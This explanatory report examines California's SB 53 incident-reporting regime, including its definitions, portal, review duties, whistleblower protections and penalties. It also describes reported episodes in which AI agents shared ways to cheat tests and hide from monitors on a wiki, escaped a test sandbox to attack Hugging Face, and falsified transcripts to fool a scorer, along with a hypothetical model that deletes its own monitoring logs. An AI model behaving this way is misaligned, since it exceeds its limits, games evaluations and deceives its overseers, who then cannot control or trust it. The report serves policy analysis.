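# Public reporting of AI incidents by regulators: tip lines, annual summaries and what they reveal about frontier model safety

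## What is public incident reporting for AI, and what is it meant to do?

AI incident reporting means telling a body with some responsibility for safety that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The reporter may be a company, a user, a victim or an employee, and the recipient may be a regulator, an emergency agency or a private database. Aviation and medicine have long had such systems, but they are new for general-purpose AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that only four jurisdictions legally required such reporting in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois now have laws similar to California's, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

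California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and it lets any member of the public file a report. State agencies must produce yearly summaries of the reports they have received, beginning on 1 January 2027.

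A 2026 episode illustrates how knowledge of an AI incident can be spread across several groups. For roughly two months, AI agents run by OpenAI used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, as a private message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes more than 15,000 edits in which the agents shared ways to cheat on the tests OpenAI gave them and to hide from human monitors. The wiki's moderators saw odd pages and began deleting them in June. The Nightingale collective, a group of outside researchers, pieced the edits together and noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company confirmed the episode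 only after Reuters published its story.

Much like the moderators, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, had to run its own investigation before it could attribute millions of automated requests to OpenAI's agents, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Some of that traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. The Foundation announced its findings in October.

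In California, each of these parties has, at least on paper, a way to report to the state. Developers file with Cal OES through an online portal that, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, is also open to the public, including moderators and researchers. An employee who works on risk can go to the Attorney General. But the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summaries contain only anonymized, aggregated information. European officials also disclosed little about the wiki. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when the report had arrived. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode.

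### What counts, and who is reporting to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a grave crime without meaningful human oversight,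 or by evading the control of its developer or user.

"Incident" has no agreed meaning. Wei and Heim use it for events that caused harm and also for near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that existing definitions disagree about near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers contribute to, accepts them, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has already happened. California's term, "critical safety incident", covers four kinds of event. Three require actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

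The reporting threshold determines which events a developer must report, and setting it at actual harm leaves out most of what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. AI incidents may not follow the same proportions, but if they do, a system that covers only harmful events will miss most of the available warnings.

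A public report, or tip, comes from someone other than the developer, such as a user, researcher or victim. A covered employee report is a protected disclosure by an employee whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Employees in other jobs, such as an engineer on an unrelated product, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In an annual summary, an agency gives anonymized and aggregated information about the reports it has reviewed. Cal OES will write one on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General will write another on covered employee reports.

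The word "reporting" covers several different activities. When a developer notifies Cal OES or a moderator files a tip, a regulator receives the information, usually in confidence. When Cal OES sends its annual summary to the Legislature and the Governor, the agency writes the summary and decides what to include, within limits that the statute sets. A company can also disclose its own failures publicly without involving an agency.

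OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six accounts of unexpected or concerning model behaviour, belongs to this last kind. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee may flag a case, and the company's investigators then assess what happened and whether to publish. The target is six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need minor investigation, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. OpenAI cautioned that the accounts do not show how often such behaviour occurs. This is a serious limitation, because the company chooses the cases and outsiders cannot tell whether the six are all the incidents or a small fraction of them. Most developers do not do even this much. When SB 53 was about to take effect, CalMatters reported that only three of 13 companies in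 a Stanford group's study regularly published incident reports.

### Four purposes, and a conflict between them

Governments want incident reports for several purposes, which require different kinds of reports. The most urgent is emergency response. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if a model poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and this notice can be short and partly wrong as long as it is early. Learning from incidents is slower and requires reports that cover causes and near misses, because the aim is to stop a failure from recurring elsewhere. A third purpose is accountability, which means establishing who was at fault and making them correct the problem or pay. Reports also serve as evidence for rule-making, for which a legislature needs comparable records over several years to see which failures the present rules do not cover.

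Learning and accountability are the hardest aims to combine. Suppose an engineer finds that the company's agents spent a weekend posting to a stranger's website, without harming anyone. If the report goes to an office that only studies failures and cannot punish the sender, the engineer has every reason to include everything, even the monitoring alert that a colleague dismissed on Saturday. If the report could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will read it first and ask whether the event has to be reported at all. If they decide it does, they will most want to leave out the dismissed alert. Over a year, an office that can impose fines will therefore receive fewer and more guarded reports than one that cannot, and most will describe harm too visible to hide rather than near misses.

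Wei and Heim say that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest that a government wanting both may have to build separate systems. Penalties may still be useful. Research they cite on data breaches found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. But it also found that where state laws exempted encrypted data, companies followed the letter of the law and did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

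Under SB 53, reports go to an emergency agency that cannot fine anyone, but the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. A frank incident report could therefore be used as evidence that the developer had not followed its framework. This gives a cautious company some reason to say little, even though the law does not penalize the incident itself.

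### The argument of the California Report

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside safety audits and a shutdown capability for the largest models. He then asked three academics to propose something more workable: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their working group took comments from more than 60 experts, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In June 2025 it published its conclusions, which provided the intellectual groundwork for SB 53.

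*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, for AI. Under this proposal, a government system would gather accounts of incidents from developers and users, combine them, and pass the findings to those who can act. The report argues that such a system is needed because nearly everything outsiders know about how developers work is what the developers have chosen or been obliged to disclose. Developers disclose least about the effects of models in use, scoring 15% on average in this area in a 2024 transparency index. Testing before release cannot fill the gap, since even a perfect safety policy will not prevent every bad outcome. Developers also lack information themselves, because much of the harm happens where they are not looking.

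Public incident reporting for AI is expected to have four benefits. Regulators would learn of harms that nobody had thought to list in advance. Companies would fix problems before they became expensive. Government and industry would share the same picture of the risks. The cost would be modest because developers would incur it only when something went wrong. Reporting also raises three difficulties: deciding which events to include, paying staff to read and investigate the reports, and underreporting, which has persisted in other fields even where reporting is compulsory.

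It is hard to dispute that companies know more than governments, and the wiki episode supports this. The promised benefits are less certain, since some are hard to reconcile with the paper's advice. The system is meant to catch unforeseen harms, but the paper recommends starting with a narrow set of reportable events so that trivial reports do not bury useful ones. A narrow list mainly catches what its drafters foresaw. The paper proposes reviewing the criteria periodically and widening them with experience, but that works only if somebody has both the evidence and the power to widen them. The low cost is also open to question. The paper cites an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory incident reports, although the paper judges the benefits likely to be far larger.

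Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, but the Legislature drew on their work within months. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law's findings cite the California Report by name, and CalMatters described the law as heavily influenced by it. The law directly follows the report's recommendations to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, and to start with a narrow definition. Business groups still thought the bill went too far. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complaining of time and money spent on "hypothetical risks". The Legislature wrote the definition of a critical safety incident into the statute, so widening it requires a new law.

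### From an event to a new rule

Incident reporting only helps if an event is detected, reported, reviewed, summarized and then used to change a rule. Information can be lost at every stage.

The first difficulty is counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and 15,000 edits to a wiki could reasonably be counted either way. Incidents can also go undetected when the signs are scattered. A developer may see a model help with a weapon, or learn that someone has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but never see the injury that follows elsewhere. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) treats this as a reason to require some reports before anyone can confirm harm. Automated monitoring is only a partial remedy, since people rather than monitors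 reported 38% of the incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

Someone then has to file a report. The reporting rate, meaning the share of reportable incidents that people report, is normally unknown because nobody has a list of the unreported ones. Whether a report is reviewed depends on staffing and the law. Cal OES must review what developers send, but it only "may" review reports from the public. Its annual summary covers reviewed incidents, so a tip that no official reads will not appear in it. The public also won't learn from the summary which models were involved, as CalMatters pointed out.

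In California, no annual summary has yet led to a new rule. In September 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways of making "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. In November, an expert panel he had convened proposed wider reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The public had learned of the attacks from companies, victims and journalists. Legislators can introduce bills on the panel's proposals from 7 December, more than three weeks before the first annual summary is due.

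## How does a report reach California's regulator, and what happens to it?

SB 53 has detailed rules for filing an incident report but few for what officials do with it. In a hypothetical case, security staff at a frontier developer discover on 1 March that a model the company uses internally to write code has been deleting entries from the logs that monitor it. The deletions have injured nobody, and the model has never left the company. The company has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. If it is, the company has until 16 March to tell Cal OES.

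### Deciding whether an event qualifies

The California Legislature put most of SB 53 in the Business and Professions Code, where section 22757.11 defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Without authorization, someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
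- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if the manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single injury makes an incident reportable if it results from tampering with the weights or from a loss of control. Property damage counts only as part of a catastrophic risk, which involves harm on a far larger scale, and it must exceed $1 billion. If a model destroyed $900 million worth of property and injured nobody, the incident would not be reportable unless the model had also deceived its developer. Some risks do not count as catastrophic whatever their size, including risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people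 could find in much the same form elsewhere.

The statute does not define "loss of control". At a legislative hearing in August 2026, John Lindsay of OpenAI said such terms have both technical and legal meanings. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he could not yet say how the law would classify that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

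The log-deleting model can qualify only as a case of deception, and the condition about risk is the difficult one. Safety staff might argue that a model able to hide its work from monitors could hide something much worse. The company's lawyers might answer that deleting a few log entries is far from causing 50 deaths. The statute offers no test for settling this, and the developer decides first. If the company agrees with its lawyers, it files nothing, and Cal OES may never learn that the question came up.

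This case would have been easy to decide under an earlier draft of the bill. In July 2025, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill covered any such deception outside a test, whether or not it raised catastrophic risk. It also covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if nobody was harmed, and any loss of control that damaged property. Legislators later narrowed these definitions, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). However, they lowered the threshold for a catastrophe, which the July draft had set at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators may reverse some of the narrowing if they take up the expert panel's November proposals for wider reporting.

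### Filing the report

Section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to maintain a mechanism through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. A report must contain four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

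The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, Cal OES's hub for cyber defence, runs the online portal for these reports. Submissions are confidential, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

In the July draft, reports went to the Attorney General, and there was no question about internal use. That question matters for cases like the deleted logs because the law requires public transparency reports only when a developer makes a model available to others, and a company may use a model internally for months before then.

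A report does not have to include the model's name, the number of people harmed, the cause of the failure or what the developer has done about it. The statute sets a minimum, so Cal OES could presumably ask for more. But a developer could meet the statute's requirement by describing the deleted logs in three sentences.

Members of the public must supply the same four items, and explaining why an incident qualifies is much harder for people outside the company. The moderators of DseWiki, for example, could have given dates and copied the strange edits, but they could hardly have known which model wrote them, whether the model was in a test designed to provoke deception, or whether OpenAI's monitoring had missed what it did. Cal OES's page is little help, because it links to the bill's full text instead of explaining the four kinds of incident.

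A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. The September analysis gives the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped someone make a bioweapon, a case where law enforcement can respond faster than Cal OES. It adds that the urgent notice does not replace the 15-day report.

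The deadline depends on what counts as discovery, which the statute also leaves undefined. In the hypothetical case, a monitoring tool might have raised an alert on 20 February that nobody read until 1 March, and the company might not have confirmed the cause until 10 March. A developer could defend any of these dates as the start of the 15 days, though using the last would give developers more time to report if they investigated slowly.

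The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the deadline for a different reason. In a joint letter that the September analysis quotes, they argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, but the final law includes no such grace period. The law does let a developer amend its report as it learns more, which addresses much of the objection to the deadline. It does not require an amendment, however, so Cal OES may receive only the initial report, written when the developer knew least.

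Developers must report incidents only if they involve frontier models. The statute encourages them to report incidents involving other general-purpose models. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models involved in her company's security incidents was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the computing threshold was set at the right level.

A developer may also be able to bypass the portal. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard, and does so, counts as complying with the state's rules, even if the standard doesn't require any reports to California. Cal OES has little to designate for now. When Governor Newsom announced his executive order in September 2026, his office said that no federal law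 required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

### Review, sharing and secrecy

Whether Cal OES has to review a report depends on who sent it. The July draft, under which the Attorney General would have received the reports, already distinguished between those the agency "shall" review and those it "may" review, so the distinction did not come from any particular concern about Cal OES.

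Cal OES has a practical reason to treat public reports differently from developers' reports. A handful of companies will file few reports about a narrow set of events, while a public portal can attract any number of complaints, many of them about ordinary chatbot errors. Having to review them all could use up the time of the few officials able to understand the serious ones. But this also means the state has no obligation to read the reports most likely to contradict a developer's account. If the developer decides that the deleted logs do not qualify and an outside researcher reports them anyway, Cal OES does not have to read the researcher's report.

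The statute does not define "review", even for developers' reports. Cal OES has no deadline for completing a review and no duty to investigate, reply to the sender or tell anyone the outcome. SB 53 also does not give it power to demand the missing log entries, question the company's staff or make the company stop using the model. The expert panel's November proposals would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

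Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and covered employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. SB 53 permits this sharing but does not require it, although CalMatters (2025) described the reports as going to legislators and the Governor, possibly with redactions. The statute does not provide for sharing reports with other developers, local governments or the owner of a website that a model has attacked. It gives Cal OES no specific procedure for warning a second company whose model also deletes logs.

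Cal OES's power to share reports also weakens the separation between the office that receives them and the one that prosecutes. Cal OES can send a report to "appropriate state agencies", a phrase broad enough to include the Attorney General's department, and SB 53 contains no promise that the state will not use a report against the company that filed it. This weakens any reassurance developers might have taken from the decision to move intake from the Attorney General to Cal OES.

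Section 22757.13 exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and reports from covered employees from the California Public Records Act. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits, and the Legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is most persuasive while an incident is under way, but the exemption has no end date. The exemption applies only to the state's records, so a wiki moderator who files a report is still free to publish the same account elsewhere.

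KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this arrangement with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose breaches. Under SB 53, the public will learn about reported incidents mainly from the details included in the anonymized annual summary.

### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

Cal OES might still learn about the deleted logs another way if the company decides they are not a critical safety incident. Section 22757.12 requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers can submit these summaries through the same portal, and must do so every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing.

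Unlike an incident report, a quarterly summary can describe a risk before anything has gone wrong. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An assessment of the coding model could therefore mention its tendency to delete logs. But the company would write both the assessment and the summary, and Cal OES would receive only the summary.

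The July draft would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites. By September, the bill instead required them to send confidential summaries to Cal OES. The trade associations still objected, writing in a letter that the three-month schedule was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the information. To address that danger, the statute requires Cal OES to restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Its provision on passing reports to other officials mentions incident reports and covered employee reports but not these summaries, so legislators may never see them.

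Cal OES may therefore have the best early evidence of a developing problem, but it can do very little with it. A summary might show that a company's models had begun evading monitors months before any reportable incident. The statute does not require Cal OES to evaluate the summary, compare it with other companies' summaries or act on it.

### Reports from employees

An engineer who thinks the company should have reported the deleted logs has a separate channel, which SB 53 placed in sections 1107 and 1107.1 of the Labor Code. Those sections protect only covered employees, whose jobs deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

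The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency and reporting rules. A frontier developer may not forbid such a disclosure by contract or policy, or retaliate against the employee for making it.

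The list of recipients does not include Cal OES, so a safety engineer who reported the deleted logs through the public portal, which looks like the obvious place, would not have this protection and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The list also leaves out journalists, although employees brought OpenAI's wiki episode to light by speaking to Reuters.

The Labor Code has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It covers all foundation models, meaning general-purpose models regardless of the computing power used to train them, and includes tampering with a model's weights that leads only to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law covers, because they must be responsible for the risk of such incidents. Covered employees may disclose information about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The Labor Code's definition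 of catastrophic risk also extends to every foundation model, so these employees can warn the Attorney General about a model too small to fall under the developer's own reporting duty.

Employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the September analysis, the office must refer calls to the appropriate authority and keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share disclosures at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

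An employee who alleges retaliation must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts can order a temporary halt to the retaliation and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. These rules probably matter more than the definition of an incident to an engineer deciding whether to risk a job by reporting missing log entries.

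Staff outside safety work can rely on the general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, and SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of its own rules. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, employees can also report breaches of those frameworks. For example, if a framework commits the company to investigating every monitoring failure and the company did not investigate one, a product engineer who noticed could report a violation. The general law does not help if the company has done something dangerous but legal.

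The trade associations saw that limit as an advantage because a rule tied to illegality has a clear scope, while people can disagree about what counts as a "substantial danger". But the California Report had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law, and suggested that policymakers consider broader protection. SB 53 provides that broader protection, but only for a small group of employees.

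The September amendments removed contractors from that group. The committee acknowledges in its analysis that the new protections therefore exclude outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws. These outsiders may be well placed to notice a problem. Mission Local reports that outside investigators did much of the research into the summer's AI cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had chosen to admit them and had limited their inquiries.

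### Penalties and the smaller developer

Large frontier developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if a developer fails to report an incident, doesn't follow its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum was $10 million before the September amendments. For a company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The trade associations still called the amount excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

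Smaller frontier developers appear to have a duty to report but face no penalty for failing to do so. Section 22757.13 requires any "frontier developer" to report, whatever its revenue, while section 22757.15 imposes the penalty on a "large frontier developer". An investor-funded start-up could train a frontier-scale model before its revenue reached $500 million. If it then concealed a critical safety incident, it would break the law but would not owe the fine.

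The section of SB 53 that creates the civil penalty applies it only to large frontier developers, and the committee's September analysis describes it the same way, although the official summary at the top of the bill mentions the penalty without referring to the developer's size. Any frontier developer that chooses a federal reporting standard and then fails to meet it also violates SB 53, but the act again sets no penalty for smaller companies. Because the act leaves duties under other laws intact, the Attorney General might find a remedy against those companies elsewhere.

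A smaller developer still has some reason to comply. Its covered employees can report a violation to the Attorney General and sue if the company punishes them for it. The protection against retaliation applies to every frontier developer.

### The first year of operation

Little is public about how the system has worked in 2026. The Governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gives Cal OES 1,914 positions and $3 billion, according to the Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 5. But the agency's work ranges from disaster recovery to emergency communications, and it is unclear how many of its staff handle AI reports. The leadership of its Cybersecurity Integration Center has changed. GovTech reported that the commander, Edward Bómbita, had left and that Matthew Sage had been appointed. In August the center also took on a new AI cyber defence programme, which will need some of the same expertise as handling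 AI reports.

GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that the California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, asked for $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds for its duties under SB 53, including about $250,000 a year for consultants. The department planned to begin hiring once it had the money, so the law was creating work for it before it had the staff it wanted.

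Officials have said more about which incidents need not be reported than about which reports the portal has received. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

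Even a full count of reports would not easily resolve her doubt. If developers had filed none, that could mean no qualifying incident had occurred, they had failed to notice one, or they had privately decided that no event qualified. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The intake rules support this argument, since Cal OES has no inspectors of its own to send to the company with the deleted logs.

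Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues give a more hopeful account in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November 2026. They see the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. They say that how officials decide which incident reports need attention first is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

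SB 53 leaves nearly all of these triage decisions to Cal OES. It can decide whether to handle a report of an injury before a report of deleted logs, whether three similar tips from strangers justify a call to the developer, and when to inform the Governor. The statute makes reading the public's reports optional, but Carnegie's emphasis on verification is a strong argument for reading them, because an office that read only developers' reports would have little to compare them with.

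Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in these decisions. Michael Chen, one of the writers, is now at Cal OES, which has to run the system he studied. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report on which SB 53 drew, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. The report states that all three finished their work on it before moving, but Cuéllar and Ball helped advise California on how to handle incident reports and now work for companies that may have to file them.

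## Did California's law require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach?

California's law, SB 53, probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it falls outside three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, is harder to rule out. A Cal OES official told legislators on 10 August that the breach was not reportable, but evidence published later that month strengthened the case that it was reportable.

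### From the breach to the outside investigation

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. To see their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. It found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

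Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). It told the public on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Three days later, OpenAI was still reviewing the incident and promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). METR published its findings on 26 August.

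SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. OpenAI knew about the breach by 21 July. If that counts as discovery, any required report was due by 5 August, three weeks before METR's findings appeared.

### The kinds of incident that require harm

Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, examined whether the law required a report within weeks of the breach. Their paper, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), quickly sets aside the three categories of incident that require actual harm.

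One of these categories concerns tampering with model weights. Hugging Face stores the weights of many models, so a break-in there could in principle lead to such an incident. But even if the agents had copied a frontier model, the category would not apply unless someone was injured.

Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The breach was the right type of event, since the statutory definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, but it was far too small. Because it caused no deaths or serious injuries, it would have had to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. That total includes damage to intangible property, so stolen data might count, but it excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares.

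Loss of control seems to fit best, and observers described the breach to Booth that way. This category has no billion-dollar test, but it requires a death or bodily injury. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. If the agents had broken into a hospital and one patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it. Whether the same containment failure is reportable can therefore depend on which target the agents choose.

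SB 53's 24-hour rule for emergencies cannot apply to an event that fits none of the four categories.

### Deception, on the facts known in July

The deception category requires no injury or damage, but an incident must meet all of these conditions:

- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
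- The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet one or more of these conditions but doubted that it met them all.

They found some evidence of deception, because the agents had tried to complete their developer's test with stolen information after getting around OpenAI's restrictions. But the agents might instead have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to mislead anyone. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

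The agents clearly defeated one of OpenAI's controls, since the environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. But under the statute, subverting a control counts only if the model used deception to do it. OpenAI says the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and a company could reasonably argue that this isn't deception.

The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception category. If a model escaped from a safety evaluation and injured someone, the developer would still have to report the loss of control. Press coverage has often misdescribed this exclusion. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local wrote that the reporting rules cover incidents outside an evaluation, including injuries and deaths.

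Even for deception, the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, such as a test in which researchers give a model a reason to lie to its monitors to see whether it does. Without the exclusion, developers might have to report the results of their own deception tests. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test also elicits trickery, but Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company. They considered this condition arguably met.

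They thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to satisfy. Models that can hack on their own could do more damage, but most improvements in AI make models more capable of harm. A breach with no injuries and limited costs is also far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people.

Some safety experts gave the breach more weight, taking it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions that no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These statements support the view that the attack revealed a greater risk. But the statute refers to how the model deceives its developer,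 so an alarming attack that involved little deception might still not qualify. The statute also does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, which could be the risk from the developer's previous model or the risk it had estimated before the incident.

### What the August investigation changed

METR's report largely answered the question of whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed its automatic scorer would read the transcripts of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. So they researched ways to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts, and managed to make one show a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Arnold and Llerena had none of this evidence when they wrote in July.

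The falsification was limited, though. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary by the Redwood researcher on the team, describes every case the investigators saw as a trial of the technique that was easy to notice. In one, the transcript showed a command that should have made the computer pause, but the result came back immediately and included a word identifying it as a test. Agents also altered some activity logs they could reach, but OpenAI did not produce the transcripts from those logs, and the investigators did not see any agent successfully edit the original records.

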